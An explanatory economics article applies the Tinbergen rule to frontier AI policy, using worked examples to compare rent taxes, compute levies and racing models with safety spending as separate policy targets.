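# Separate policy instruments for AI rents, racing and safety underinvestment

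## What does the rule of one instrument per target say, and what are the three targets in AI?

Under the Tinbergen rule, a government that wants to reach several independent targets needs at least as many independent policy instruments. The Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen, who worked on problems such as full employment, stable prices and the balance of payments, set out the rule in *On the Theory of Economic Policy* (1952). Governments now face a similar problem with frontier AI developers, the companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that build the most capable AI models. Governments may want to reach three targets, which are a share of these companies' unusually high profits, a slower race between them, and more spending on safety. The rule implies that a single tax on AI profits will usually not be enough to reach all three.

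A target is a result that a government wants, such as $20 billion a year in revenue from AI companies. An instrument is something the government can set directly, such as the tax rate on those companies' profits. The pace of AI research is also a target, and a legal limit on the computing power used for that research would be an instrument.

### The algebra

Economists usually take tax rates and the like as known and work out what follows for revenue or employment. Tinbergen (1952), in *Interdependence and Consistency of Economic Policies*, turned the problem round: the government has already fixed its targets, and the settings of the instruments are the unknowns. If the effects are linear, the whole problem fits on one line:

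y = Ax

Here y is the list of targets and x is the list of instrument settings. A is a table (a matrix) in which each entry gives the change in one target when one instrument goes up by one point. The government picks y and solves for x.

*The theory of economic policy* (Acocella, Di Bartolomeo and Hughes Hallett, 2011) explains that to reach any targets y it chooses, a government needs at least as many instruments as targets, but that this is not sufficient. The instruments must also be linearly independent, meaning that no mix of the others can reproduce any one instrument's effects. With too few independent instruments, the government usually can't reach all its targets at once. With more than enough, many settings reach the same targets, and the government needs some further reason to choose between them.

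Suppose, using invented numbers, that each percentage point of an ordinary profit tax on AI developers raises 1 unit of revenue and slows research by 0.2 units. The government wants 20 units of revenue and a slowdown of 10 units. A 20% tax raises the right amount of revenue but slows research by only 4 units. A 50% tax slows research by the right amount but raises 50 units of revenue. A single rate can meet both targets only if the government happens to want revenue and slowdown in the five-to-one ratio that this tax produces.

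Now add a compute levy, a charge on the computing power that developers use to build or run AI. Suppose each point of the levy raises 0.5 units of revenue and slows research by 1 unit. Writing t for the profit tax and c for the levy, the government has to solve:

t + 0.5c = 20 (revenue)

0.2t + c = 10 (slowdown)

From the second line, c = 10 − 0.2t. Substituting this into the first line gives 0.9t = 15, so the profit tax should be about 16.7 and the levy about 6.7.

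| Settings | Revenue | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Profit tax 20 | 20 | 4 |
| Profit tax 50 | 50 | 10 |
| Profit tax 16.7 and compute levy 6.7 | 20 | 10 |

Both taxes affect both targets here, as is usual. The rule requires at least as many instruments as targets, but each instrument can affect more than one target. Because the effects overlap, the government has to choose the rates together. For example, the profit tax can be lower than 20 because the levy already raises 3.3 units of revenue.

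The requirement that instruments be independent is easy to overlook because governments tend to count taxes by name. Suppose the government replaces the compute levy with a special surcharge on AI profits that raises 2 units of revenue per point and slows research by 0.4. It then has two taxes, but they count as one instrument under the rule because each of them, and any mixture of them, produces one unit of slowdown for every five of revenue.

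Tobin (1990), in *On the theory of macroeconomic policy*, argued that fiscal and monetary policy cannot together deliver both full employment and stable prices, because their effects on those two goals are proportional, apart from small, temporary effects on exchange rates. But the mix of the two policies does affect how national output divides between investment and consumption. Whether two instruments are independent therefore depends on the government's targets.

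Taxes can also overlap in less visible ways. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood prove that a constant tax on consumption has the same effects as a tax on labour income combined with a one-off tax on the capital people start with, provided the government adjusts its savings to match. By their formula, a 25 percent consumption tax is equivalent to taxing labour income and initial capital at 20 percent each. In their model, a government that already had both of those taxes would gain no new instrument by adding the consumption tax.

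Differences between the effects of two taxes usually come from a difference in the base, the thing taxed. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) gives an example from data centres, the buildings full of chips on which AI runs. A tax on the electricity a data centre uses encourages its owner to use less, while a tax on the capacity it reserves from the grid encourages steadier and more predictable demand.

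The algebra also has a weakness. The entries in the matrix record how companies respond to policy, and companies may respond differently once they expect the policy. The economist Robert Lucas made this objection to the whole Tinbergen approach in 1976. Acocella and his co-authors do not think it defeats the approach, since private firms and households can rarely offset a policy completely and would seldom want to. But it does mean that a government cannot infer the effects of a new AI tax from the past behaviour of developers who never faced one.

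### Which instrument for which target?

Even when a government has enough instruments to guarantee that the right settings exist, it may not find them, particularly if different agencies control different instruments and each watches only its own target. Mundell (1962), in *The Appropriate Use of Monetary and Fiscal Policy*, studied this problem for a country with a fixed exchange rate, two goals (full employment without inflation, and balance-of-payments equilibrium) and two instruments (the interest rate and the government budget).

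Suppose the country has full employment but a payments deficit, and it uses the budget to reduce the deficit. Higher taxes cut spending on imports and close the gap, but they also threaten a recession, so the central bank lowers interest rates. Spending recovers, imports return to their old level, and the lower interest rate drives capital abroad. The deficit comes back larger than before, and the next round makes it larger still. If the country instead uses interest rates to manage the balance of payments and the budget to maintain employment, each round leaves a smaller deficit. Mundell concluded that governments should pair each policy with the objective it influences most.

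"Most influence" here refers to the ratio of an instrument's effects on revenue and pace. In the AI example, the profit tax raises five units of revenue for each unit of slowdown, while the levy raises half a unit. The profit tax should therefore be assigned to revenue and the levy to pace. The assignment would be the same if the levy were four times as strong, with each point raising 2 units of revenue and slowing research by 4, even though the levy would then affect both revenue and pace more than the profit tax does.

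Suppose a revenue office controls the profit tax and a separate AI office controls the levy, with both starting at zero. The revenue office sets its tax at 20. The AI office sees a slowdown of only 4 and sets its levy at 6. That brings revenue to 23, so the revenue office cuts its tax to 17, and the AI office raises its levy to 6.6. Within another round or two they are close to the solution, and neither office needs to know the whole matrix to get there.

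If the two offices swap instruments, the error grows tenfold with every round. In an example where the profit tax starts at 20 and the levy at 6, which is already close to right, the revenue office collects 3 units too much and cuts the levy to zero. The slowdown drops to 4, so the AI office raises the profit tax to 50, which also raises revenue to 50. To bring revenue back to 20, the revenue office would have to set the levy at minus 60, which means paying developers a large subsidy for using computing power. Research would then run far faster than if the government had done nothing. A government that knew the matrix exactly could solve the equations instead, but nobody knows the matrix for AI that precisely, and tax authorities and AI regulators are likely to be separate bodies.

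### The three targets in AI

The revenue target concerns rents. A rent is income above what was needed to bring about the activity that earned it. For an investment, this means any return above the normal return, which is the risk-adjusted return an investor needs in order to invest at all. If investors would have financed a new model for a return of 10 percent and it earns them 30 percent, the extra 20 percentage points are rent. Korinek and Lockwood discuss taxation as a way to raise revenue and explicitly leave aside its use to steer behaviour or correct harm.

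Those other uses of taxation start from externalities, which are costs or benefits of an action that fall on others and are not reflected in its price. Faivre and Cen give the example of AEP Ohio, an electricity company that told households to expect a $27 increase in their bills in June 2025, partly because of demand from data centres. The two remaining targets in AI involve different kinds of externalities.

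Racing means developing AI faster than the developers would choose if they decided together. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three labs during a "takeoff period", which runs from a model that automates machine learning engineering to one that surpasses human experts in every field. In the baseline scenario, the racing labs get through this period in 18 months. They would take 69 months under a common rule that limits the pace of research for every developer at once. The labs go faster when racing because each bears only part of the danger its speed creates, and because arriving early improves its chance of winning the prize, the part of the expected gain that goes only to the commercial leader. Both durations come from an illustrative scenario that assumes a 75 percent probability of catastrophe at full speed, and Gan does not offer them as estimates.

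Safety underinvestment means spending less on preventing harm than would be best for everyone affected. A developer might skip a costly safeguard against fake intimate images because the victims bear the harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses such images to illustrate that companies have too little reason to reduce harms to third parties, especially when the harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel, in *Racing to Safety*, say that labs invest tens to hundreds of times as much in making AI powerful as in making it safe. That ratio does not prove underinvestment by itself, since the best division of spending need not be equal. Their stronger argument is that labs keep the rewards of powerful AI while society bears the gravest risks.

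The rule requires three instruments only if the three targets are separate. If achieving one target automatically achieved another, the government would not need a separate instrument for the second.

Rents can exist without a race. A company that owned a unique dataset could earn rents from it for years with no rival. In Gan's model, a common rule stops the labs from hurrying, but one of them still wins a prize as large as before. The pace can also change a good deal while the prize stays the same. If an early arrival counts for half as much in deciding who wins, the racing labs cut research from 50 percent of their computing power to 8 percent.

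A race can also run before anyone makes a profit. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) describes the frontier labs as losing money today, so the AI rent depends on future margins that competition could still erode. Developers can race on their investors' money as long as those investors believe in the prize, and a tax on current profits would raise little in the meantime. Rents and racing are still connected, because a smaller expected prize weakens the race in Gan's model. That connection puts a nonzero number in the matrix, but the two remain separate targets.

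Finally, safety underinvestment can occur without a race. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a single provider of a language model that supplies several competing firms. The provider has no rival at its own level but may still invest too little in safety, because others receive part of the benefit without fully paying for it. The competing firms generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit, so competition does not always reduce safety. Perfect coordination between labs would not solve the problem either, because the common rule in Gan's model maximises the labs' joint gain and excludes losses to anyone else.

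Improving safety can make the race worse. In Gan's model, raising every lab's safety effort from 5 to 25 percent of computing power lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 53.6 percent, but the labs increase their research from 50 to 75 percent. The model probably exaggerates this increase, because its labs lose nothing by taking computing power away from their customers. Some increase is still plausible, because safer research makes speeding up less dangerous for the lab that does it.

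The number of targets depends on what the government wants. Tinbergen (1998), in *Problems of planning economic policy*, a reprint of a 1959 article, treats the choice of aims as the first decision in designing any policy, and the number of aims as an influence on the range of means it will need. If the only harm a government worries about is catastrophe, there is some case for treating pace and safety spending as two means of reducing that risk, which would leave two targets, revenue and risk. In Gan's scenario, a common rule cuts the probability of catastrophe to 5.8 percent with safety effort at its original level, and the higher safety effort then lowers it only to 4.1 percent. But many of the harms that developers neglect, such as fake intimate images, have little to do with how fast research moves, and a slower race would leave them largely as they are.

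## How can a tax take the rents of AI developers without changing what they do?

Developers would go ahead even without their rents, so a tax on rents alone would not change their plans. But company accounts do not separate rents from the normal return and the reward for risk. A cash-flow tax works without anyone having to identify the rents, but only if the government also pays companies when they lose money.

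### Where AI rents come from

Market power is the most obvious source of rents. A developer with few rivals can charge well above its costs, and Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI* lists the expense of training frontier models among the barriers to entry. Rents also come from valuable assets that competitors cannot reproduce, such as a unique dataset. Korinek and Lockwood compare such assets to land, the classic source of rent, but warn that some assets only look fixed. For example, the known deposits of rare earths, which are used in computer hardware, are fixed in the short run, but high prices encourage companies to look for more, and a heavy tax on deposits would discourage the search.

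Scarce chips and scarce talent also produce rents, but the developers may not keep them. The chip maker can raise its prices when chips are short, and researchers can ask for very high pay when few people know how to train a frontier model. The developer deducts both costs before its profit is taxed, so a tax on that profit misses these rents. The government would have to tax the chip maker's profits and the researchers' incomes instead.

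A large profit may also include compensation for risk, which is not rent. Suppose that, after allowing for the normal return, a project costs 100 and has a 25 percent chance of returning 600, and otherwise returns nothing. The average return is 150, so the rent is the expected surplus of 50. If the project succeeds, the accounts will show a profit of 500, but an investor would need 300 of that to make up for the three-in-four chance of losing the 100. Economists call this 300 a quasi-rent, which looks like excess profit afterwards but is compensation for the earlier risk.

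A tax authority that looks at the industry after the outcome is known sees the winners' profits but not the losses of the failed companies, which no longer exist. It can therefore easily mistake the whole 500 for rent.

### The cash-flow tax

The economist E. C. Brown proposed the classic version in 1948. It has three rules:

1. The company deducts all its spending at once. It subtracts the full price of a data centre in the year it pays for it, instead of a slice each year.
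2. The company cannot deduct interest or other financing costs.
3. If the company spends more than it receives, the government refunds the tax rate times the shortfall.

With a 40 percent tax, the developer in the example spends 100 and gets 40 back, so the project costs it 60. If the project succeeds, the developer pays 240 of the 600 in tax and keeps 360. A 25 percent chance of 360 is worth 90, so the expected surplus is 30, down from 50. The project still goes ahead, and the government expects to gain the other 20.

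The tax reduces the developer's cost and return by the same proportion, so it cannot make a profitable project unprofitable. A developer that expects to make 50 on an outlay of 100 without the tax would expect to make 30 on an outlay of 60 with a 40 percent tax. Even at 80 percent, the expected surplus would be 10. The Australian tax site Austaxpolicy describes the government as an implicit partner in the business, which shares in success and failure without reducing the investor's percentage yield.

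Without the refund, the developer pays the 40 percent tax on its profit of 500 if the project succeeds and gets nothing back if it fails. Success then leaves it with 400 after 200 in tax. A 25 percent chance of 400 is worth 100, which equals the project's cost, so the expected surplus is zero. A slightly less promising project, one that would return 560 on success, has an expected surplus of 40 before the tax but loses 6 on average after it, so the developer would drop it.

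Large companies lose less from the missing refund. A company that runs four such projects and succeeds with one spends 400, receives 600 and pays tax on a profit of 200. It keeps 120, or 30 per project, the same as it would with refunds, because the failures reduce the tax on the success. A start-up with a single project has no other profits to set a loss against. A profit tax without refunds therefore favours established companies like Google, and could strengthen the market power that produces rents.

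Interest is not deductible because the immediate deduction already exempts the normal return. Suppose money costs 5 percent a year, and a safe project costs 100 now and returns 105 next year. The government refunds 40 now and collects 42 a year later, which is worth 40 today, so it takes nothing from a project that earns no rent. If the developer borrowed the remaining 60 and could also deduct the 3 of interest, a project returning only 103 would break even. The tax would then subsidise projects that earn less than the cost of capital.

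An ordinary corporate tax can approach the same result by spreading the deduction for equipment over several years and letting companies deduct interest. In *The future of tax policy*, a short summary of their research, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) suggest that a corporate tax with suitable deductions could capture rents. But they point out in their longer paper that if companies can deduct interest and also write off equipment quickly, the effective tax rate on debt-financed investment may fall below zero.

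### Would it work in practice?

The refund is the weakest part of the design. CIS's *Cashflow Tax for Australia* (2025), a critique from an Australian think tank, argues that no government can credibly promise to refund losses in full. Norway is a partial counterexample. Since 2022 its special petroleum tax has allowed immediate deductions and refunded the tax value of losses, according to the online encyclopedia entry *Cash-Flow Tax*. But Norway's oil fields can't move abroad, and few people doubt that they produce rents.

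Frontier developers' losses would test the promise straight away. OpenAI had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*), so a tax on realised profit would have collected nothing from it. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $17 billion in the same quarter, after a profit of $974 million the quarter before (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Under a 40 percent tax with refunds, a taxable loss the size of OpenAI's would have cost the government about $4.4 billion for that quarter.

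A government can avoid writing such cheques by letting companies carry losses forward, with interest, and deduct them from later profits. This works for a developer that eventually succeeds, but one that fails gets nothing back because it never has a profit to deduct its losses from.

CIS also objects that the government would need to know every company's cost of capital. That is a fair objection to carrying losses forward, because the government must then choose an interest rate. Under the original design, the government pays the refund at once and needs no such rate. CIS's worry about entrepreneurial returns is harder to answer. The tax is neutral only if developers can deduct everything they put in, and they can't deduct unpaid effort. Suppose the founders in the example also contribute effort that they value at 40. Their expected surplus before the tax is 10, but the tax leaves them expecting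 only 30 in money for that effort, so they abandon the project.

*Some economics of mining taxation* raises a similar objection, that Brown's tax does reduce the incentive to mine. It also argues that taxing profits weakens the incentive to keep costs down, since the government bears part of every cost. There is still a case for a rent tax, but these objections are reasons to keep the rate well below 100 percent.

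### How heavily should governments tax rents?

Korinek and Lockwood recommend taxing rents heavily wherever governments can identify them, and leaving the normal return alone. Taxing the normal return discourages saving and investment, whereas taxing a true rent does not. They expect this distinction to matter more as AI replaces workers. Capital now earns only about a third of national income, so separating its rents from its normal returns brings limited benefits. If that share rises, taxes on labour will raise less. In their model, the most that a labour tax can raise, as a share of output, is

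(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

where α is capital's share of income and ε measures how much people cut back their work when their take-home pay falls. If ε is 0.5, the maximum drops from 50 percent of output when capital earns a third of income to under 10 percent when it earns nine-tenths.

They also consider a government that cannot tell rents from normal returns and has to tax both at the same rate. If it could raise consumption taxes without limit, it would not need to tax the normal return. If consumption taxes are capped, rents raise the best tax rate on capital. A higher rate discourages some investment, but the part that falls on rents raises money for redistribution without discouraging investment. The best rate is higher still if rents make up more of total income or belong to fewer people.

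So the difficulty of finding rents is a poor reason to leave capital untaxed. However, a single-rate tax changes what developers do, because some of it falls on returns they need. The result also depends on rents coming from assets in fixed supply, so it doesn't justify a high tax on the quasi-rents of a developer that took a large risk and happened to succeed.

The economist Matthew Weinzierl, who discussed an earlier version of the paper, is less worried about taxing capital. In *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood* (2025), he argues that if AI makes societies extremely rich, a little less investment will hardly matter. He adds that taxing the owners of AI could help people see the economic system as legitimate, and that supporting displaced workers is more urgent than refining the tax code. His point about abundance is persuasive for a distant future in which AI produces most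 of what people want, but less so today, when developers still have to raise money for each new data centre.

A compute tax is a poor way to collect rents because it falls on every chip, whether or not the chip earns more than a normal return. Korinek and Lockwood compare it to taxing steel during the industrial revolution. They would rather tax AI services sold to consumers than the computing power businesses use in production, as long as people still do most of the consuming. They see a larger role for compute taxes if autonomous AI systems one day own much of the economy's capital and reinvest their earnings. They would also accept a tax on chip makers' monopoly profits, which are rents. Korinek is an unpaid member of Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, but the company had no say in the analysis.

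Korinek and Lockwood's objection applies only to compute taxes meant to raise revenue, since their paper does not analyse taxes meant to reduce harms such as existential risk from AI. A government that taxed compute to slow research would want the fall in investment that they count as a drawback.

Critics who expect AI taxes to slow innovation mostly have in mind taxes such as those on computing power, automation and tokens, the small units of text that AI models process. In *Bad Taxes Would Slow AI Innovation*, the technology think tank ITIF objects to all three and says they would fall hardest on small firms, which find it harder to absorb the cost. In *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake*, also for ITIF, Ostertag (2026) adds that a compute tax would drive investment abroad. But ITIF accepts that governments may need to rethink how they tax corporate profits and capital gains, so its argument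 does not rule out a rent tax.

Taxes on revenue have a similar defect. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) warns that a proposed US tax on data centres' gross revenue could exceed their profit. For example, a company with a 2 percent profit margin would owe 150 percent of its profit under a 3 percent revenue tax.

The Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* describes how the aims of such taxes conflict. A tax that sharply reduces AI use shrinks its own base, while one that raises a lot of money probably does little to slow AI down.

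### Thresholds, windfall taxes and public stakes

Governments unwilling to pay refunds can approximate a rent tax in several ways. The table applies each to the same project, which costs 100 and has a 25 percent chance of returning 600.

| Arrangement | Developer's expected surplus | Government's expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| No tax | 50 | 0 |
| 40% cash-flow tax with refunds | 30 | 20 |
| 40% tax on profit, no refunds | 0 | 50 |
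| 40% tax on profit above 10, no refunds | 1 | 49 |
| 40% tax on profit above 300, no refunds | 30 | 20 |
| Government pays 40 of the cost for a 40% stake | 30 | 20 |
| Government buys a 40% stake at its market value of 60 | 50 | 0 |
| Government takes a 40% stake for nothing | −10, so no project | 0 |

An excess-profit tax exempts profits up to a threshold, usually some percentage of a company's invested capital. Hebous, Prihardini and Vernon-Lin (2022), in *Excess Profit Taxes*, explain that governments can design such a tax to fall only on rents. One method is an allowance for corporate capital, which lets a company deduct a normal return on its capital each year. This allowance works well for a safe business, but a threshold of 10 percent hardly helps a project that usually fails. To match the cash-flow tax here, the government would have to exempt the first 300 of profit, a figure it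 could calculate only if it knew the odds of success.

Windfall taxes are usually temporary, and governments impose them after profits have already jumped. Hebous, in *Has the Time Come for Excess Profit Taxes?*, considers them generally less desirable than a well-designed permanent tax, because they raise money without repairing the tax system. They are also likely to tax quasi-rents. *Some economics of mining taxation* criticises Australia's proposed tax on mining "super profits" on these grounds, saying it involved some expropriation. An unexpected windfall tax can't change a finished project, but the next developer will expect one, which will reduce its expected surplus from 50 to zero.

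If the government takes an equity stake and pays its share of the costs from the start, the result is identical to a cash-flow tax. If it buys shares later at the market price, that price already includes the rents investors expect, so the government gains only if AI turns out to be more profitable than they thought. Korinek and Lockwood value public stakes partly as insurance, since the stakes pay most if AI takes over the most work and erodes revenue from labour taxes. Shares can also gain value long before a company reports a profit, which matters with developers that are still losing money.

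The government could instead require companies to hand over shares, and Faivre and Cen mention several proposals for equity taxes on AI companies. In the example, taking 40 percent of the project's shares without paying any of its costs would stop the project if the developer expected the levy. A surprise levy would work like a windfall tax and have the same effect on the next investor's expectations.

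### Profit shifting

Even a perfectly designed cash-flow tax can affect where a developer carries out a project, though not whether it goes ahead. The developer expects a surplus of 30 after a 40 percent tax at home, but would expect 42.5 in a country with the same kind of tax at 15 percent. It may be able to get the lower rate without moving any researchers or data centres. A company can transfer the rights to its model to a subsidiary in a low-tax country and have its other offices pay that subsidiary for using the model. Those offices deduct the payments as costs in the countries where the customers are, and the subsidiary is taxed on them at the lower rate.

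Windfall Trust cites estimates that profit shifting costs governments between $100 billion and $240 billion a year. Rents are especially easy to shift, since much of them comes from software and know-how, which a company can move to another country on paper. Hebous expects an excess-profit tax in a single country to face the same pressure as existing corporate taxes, and suggests that countries coordinate by dividing taxable profit according to where sales take place. This would make profit harder to shift, because companies can relocate patents much more easily than customers.

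The problem is worst for countries that import their AI. In the model in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, the rent leaves such a country as a licence fee to a foreign owner, and local companies deduct the fee before they pay corporate tax. The country can reach the rent by taxing the fee as it crosses the border or by taxing the AI company's local revenue. However, it has to give up some neutrality to collect anything, because both taxes apply to gross payments and a foreign developer would owe them even in a year when it made a loss.

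An international agreement could ease that trade-off. Under Pillar One, a plan that countries negotiated through the OECD, the largest multinationals would count any profit above 10 percent of revenue as residual profit, and the countries where their customers are could tax a quarter of it. If a developer made a profit of $30 billion on revenue of $100 billion, those countries could together tax $5 billion of the profit. A country with a tenth of the sales could tax $500 million of that. Residual profit is only a rough measure of rent, because a developer that owns expensive data centres needs a wide margin to earn a normal return on them.

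The plan has stalled, mainly because of American objections, and a companion agreement on a minimum tax rate of 15 percent is going ahead but does not apply to American multinationals. The United States has less need of either because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are based there. Windfall Trust reports that Google pays more than 80 percent of its corporate tax in the United States but earns less than half of its revenue there.

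## What makes developers race, and which instruments act on speed?

A well-designed rent tax doesn't change developers' plans, so it does little for a government that wants them to slow down. To change the pace of research, an instrument has to reduce what a developer gains by being fast or limit how fast it can go. Researchers who model AI races disagree about how strong such an instrument needs to be, largely because they assume different things about what rivals can see and how quickly rivals can respond.

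### Winning by cutting corners

Much of this work goes back to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman 2013), a short technical report that later appeared in a journal in 2016. In its model, several teams compete to build the first true AI. Each team has a capability c and picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins, so a weaker team can beat a stronger one by taking more risk. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster.

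A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the level of enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake it by dropping its own safety just below s − D, which gives it a chance of success of about s − D. If it holds back, it gets s(1 − e), the leader's chance of success times the value of watching the leader succeed. So it holds back only if

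s(1 − e) ≥ s − D, which means s ≤ D/e

The leader picks the highest safety level that keeps it in front. That level is D/e when its lead, D, is smaller than the enmity between developers, e, and complete safety when the lead is larger. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60 percent. Full enmity (e = 1) raises that chance to 80 percent.

Enmity measures what a team loses when someone else wins, much as the prize does in later models. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing it by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging teams. By their formula, if two teams have capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, cutting enmity from 1 to 0.5 lowers the average chance of disaster from 67 to 42 percent. They also found that ignorance lowers the risk. With enmity at 1, the chance would be 50 percent instead of 67 if neither team knew any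 capabilities, even its own.

The model doesn't separate racing from safety underinvestment, because a team can only go faster by taking fewer precautions. It also has no dates, so no team can decide to wait a month.

### The price of a month's delay

In Gan's model, safety effort is fixed and each lab chooses only how much of its computing power to spend on research. More research shortens the takeoff period but leaves less time to learn how to make each new model safe. A catastrophe at any lab destroys every lab's payoff.

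If nothing goes wrong, the labs compete for the prize through what economists call a logit contest. If lab n arrives after Tₙ months, its chance of winning is

e^(−kTₙ) / (e^(−kT₁) + e^(−kT₂) + … )

with one term in the bottom line for each lab. Only the gaps between arrival dates matter, and k measures how much they matter. In the baseline k is 0.075 a month, so a one-year lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5. A lab that is a year ahead of two level rivals wins 55 percent of the time, against a third when all three are level.

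If one of the three labs arrives a month later, the wait itself lowers its expected payoff by 0.25 percent, the monthly discount rate r. The delay also worsens its odds of winning the prize, which lowers its expected payoff by a further k(N − 1)p/N, where N is the number of labs and p is the prize's share of everything they have at stake. With k at 0.075 and p at one half, this second loss is 0.075 × 2 × 0.5 / 3, or 2.5 percent, which brings the total to 2.75 percent.

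In return, the world becomes a little safer. But the lab's own work creates only a third of the danger, so waiting alone achieves only a third of what the same delay would achieve if all three labs waited. The lab accepts the month only if a month's delay by everyone would reduce cumulative hazard by at least three times 2.75 percent. In general, the hurdle is

Nr + k(N − 1)p

which is about 8.3 percent a month here. Cumulative hazard adds up the danger month by month, and a total of H gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−H). When that probability is 75 percent, a cut of 8.3 percentage points in H lowers it to about 73 percent. A racing lab would refuse to wait a month for anything less.

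Under a common rule, all the labs wait together, so no lab's odds of winning change. The labs also count the whole danger, so they accept a month's delay if it cuts the danger by only 0.25 percent. When they race, they require a cut 33 times as large, or 8.25 percent. Of this, 0.25 points come from discounting, 0.5 from the hazard externality (the danger that each lab imposes on the others) and 7.5 from the contest.

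| What pushes the labs to hurry, besides discounting | Hurdle, % a month | Research, % of computing power | Probability of catastrophe, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest and hazard externality (racing) | 8.3 | 50 | 75 |
| Contest only | 2.75 | 3.1 | 33 |
| Hazard externality only | 0.75 | 0.33 | 11.8 |
| Neither (common rule) | 0.25 | 0.06 | 5.8 |

The share of the danger that comes from the contest depends on whether the contest or the hazard externality is removed first. Ending the contest first closes 91 percent of the gap in probability between racing and the common rule. Removing the hazard externality first lowers the probability to 33 percent, and ending the contest then accounts for only 39 percent of the gap. The average of the two shares is 65 percent. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A lab that counts only a third of the danger it creates acts as if every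 gain from speed were three times as large, including the gain from better odds of the prize.

The results also depend on the assumed risk. When Gan repeats the exercise with a 25 percent probability of catastrophe at full speed, the hurdle falls to 1.7 percent a month, and a common rule lowers the probability to 3.8 percent. The contest now accounts for 69 percent of the gap if it is counted first, 20 percent if it is counted last and 44 percent on average. An instrument that weakened the contest would therefore do less good in this lower-risk scenario.

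These figures all come from Gan's illustrative scenario. Gan takes the 18-month takeoff, 75 percent probability and three labs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing labs spend half their computing power on research, and solves for the value of k that makes this choice rational. So the large role of the contest partly follows from the assumption that labs are racing hard.

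If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8 percent, no value of k fits, because discounting and the hazard externality alone would push research past 50 percent. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the probability of catastrophe at 5 to 10 percent. Those estimates are not conditional on a fast takeoff, so they should be lower than the model's figure. But if the true probability is that low, labs would hurry even without a prize.

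The common rule is also close to a complete pause in research. It has to be severe because, in the model, computing power keeps doubling every six months and research has diminishing returns. Cutting research from 50 to 25 percent of computing power only delays the end of the takeoff from 18 months to 22. If a rule is allowed to delay it by at most a year, the best limit on research is 7.7 percent of computing power, and the probability of catastrophe is still 47 percent.

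A lab that slowed down alone would reduce the risk much less than this rule does when it binds every lab. If one lab cut its research to 0.06 percent, its two rivals would cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent. The probability of catastrophe would fall to 57 percent, a drop about 27 percent as large as the one from a common rule. If one lab cut its research to 10 percent, the probability would fall to 68 percent, compared with 52 percent if every lab did the same.

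A voluntary pledge by all three labs wouldn't last in this model either. Once everyone had slowed down, speeding up by a month would add only 0.25 percent to cumulative hazard, far too little to deter a lab whose hurdle is 8.3 percent.

### When rivals can see each other

In Gan's model, each lab chooses a research share and keeps it, so it can't respond to a rival's restraint by holding back too. This matters because the people who run real labs say they might do so. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed but doubted that anyone could enforce one.

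*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each decide when to stop development permanently. When the danger is small relative to the profits from a better AI model, each firm keeps developing whatever the other does. When the danger is large, each prefers to stop if and only if the other does.

If firms see each other's decisions immediately, the race ends no later than the point where the danger of another step outweighs the proportional gain in profit, even for a firm whose rival stands still. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will notice and stop too. If firms learn of each other's decisions slowly, or if each suspects that the other would never stop, both may race until disaster strikes. Faster detection doesn't always help, because at intermediate levels of trust it can tempt each firm to wait for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself.

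A second paper, Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), lets the firms change speed at any time. A firm's top speed is 1, and safety knowledge advances at a slower speed g. There is no danger while the leading firm is level with or behind safety knowledge, and the danger grows as the firm pulls ahead. A firm's own progress raises its profit at rate a, and its rival's progress lowers that profit at rate b. Pacing means the leader goes no faster than safety knowledge.

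| Effective hazard of racing | Which behaviour can last |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(a − b) | Racing only |
| Between the two limits | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)a | Pacing only |

The effective hazard is a single rate that sums up the danger of racing, and 1 − g is the extra speed that racing brings. If both firms speed up, each firm's profit growth rises by (1 − g)(a − b). A firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing gives up growth of (1 − g)a. In the middle range, the effective hazard is greater than the growth each firm gains when both race, but smaller than the growth a firm gives up by slowing down alone.

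For example, with a = 2, b = 1 and g = 0.5, the limits are 0.5 and 1. Fudenberg and Koh work through a case with an effective hazard of 0.9, in which one firm has a small lead. If the leader slows down until its rival catches up, and both then race, its payoff is 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races from the start. The leader would slow down if its rival was going to pace, but not if its rival was going to race.

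In that middle range, a government has to give each firm good reason to expect the other to hold back. A law that binds both firms, or reliable monitoring, could do this, and the government may not need to change either firm's profits. Below the lower limit, neither firm would hold back even if each could fully observe the other, so the government would need an instrument that makes racing less profitable or forbids it.

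Monitoring is hard because labs develop models internally before they release them. A firm that races in secret for a time L gains a lead of L(1 − g) before its rival can react. In the middle range, pacing may fail if L is too long. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators who work inside the labs, such as staff of the nonprofit METR, could shorten L.

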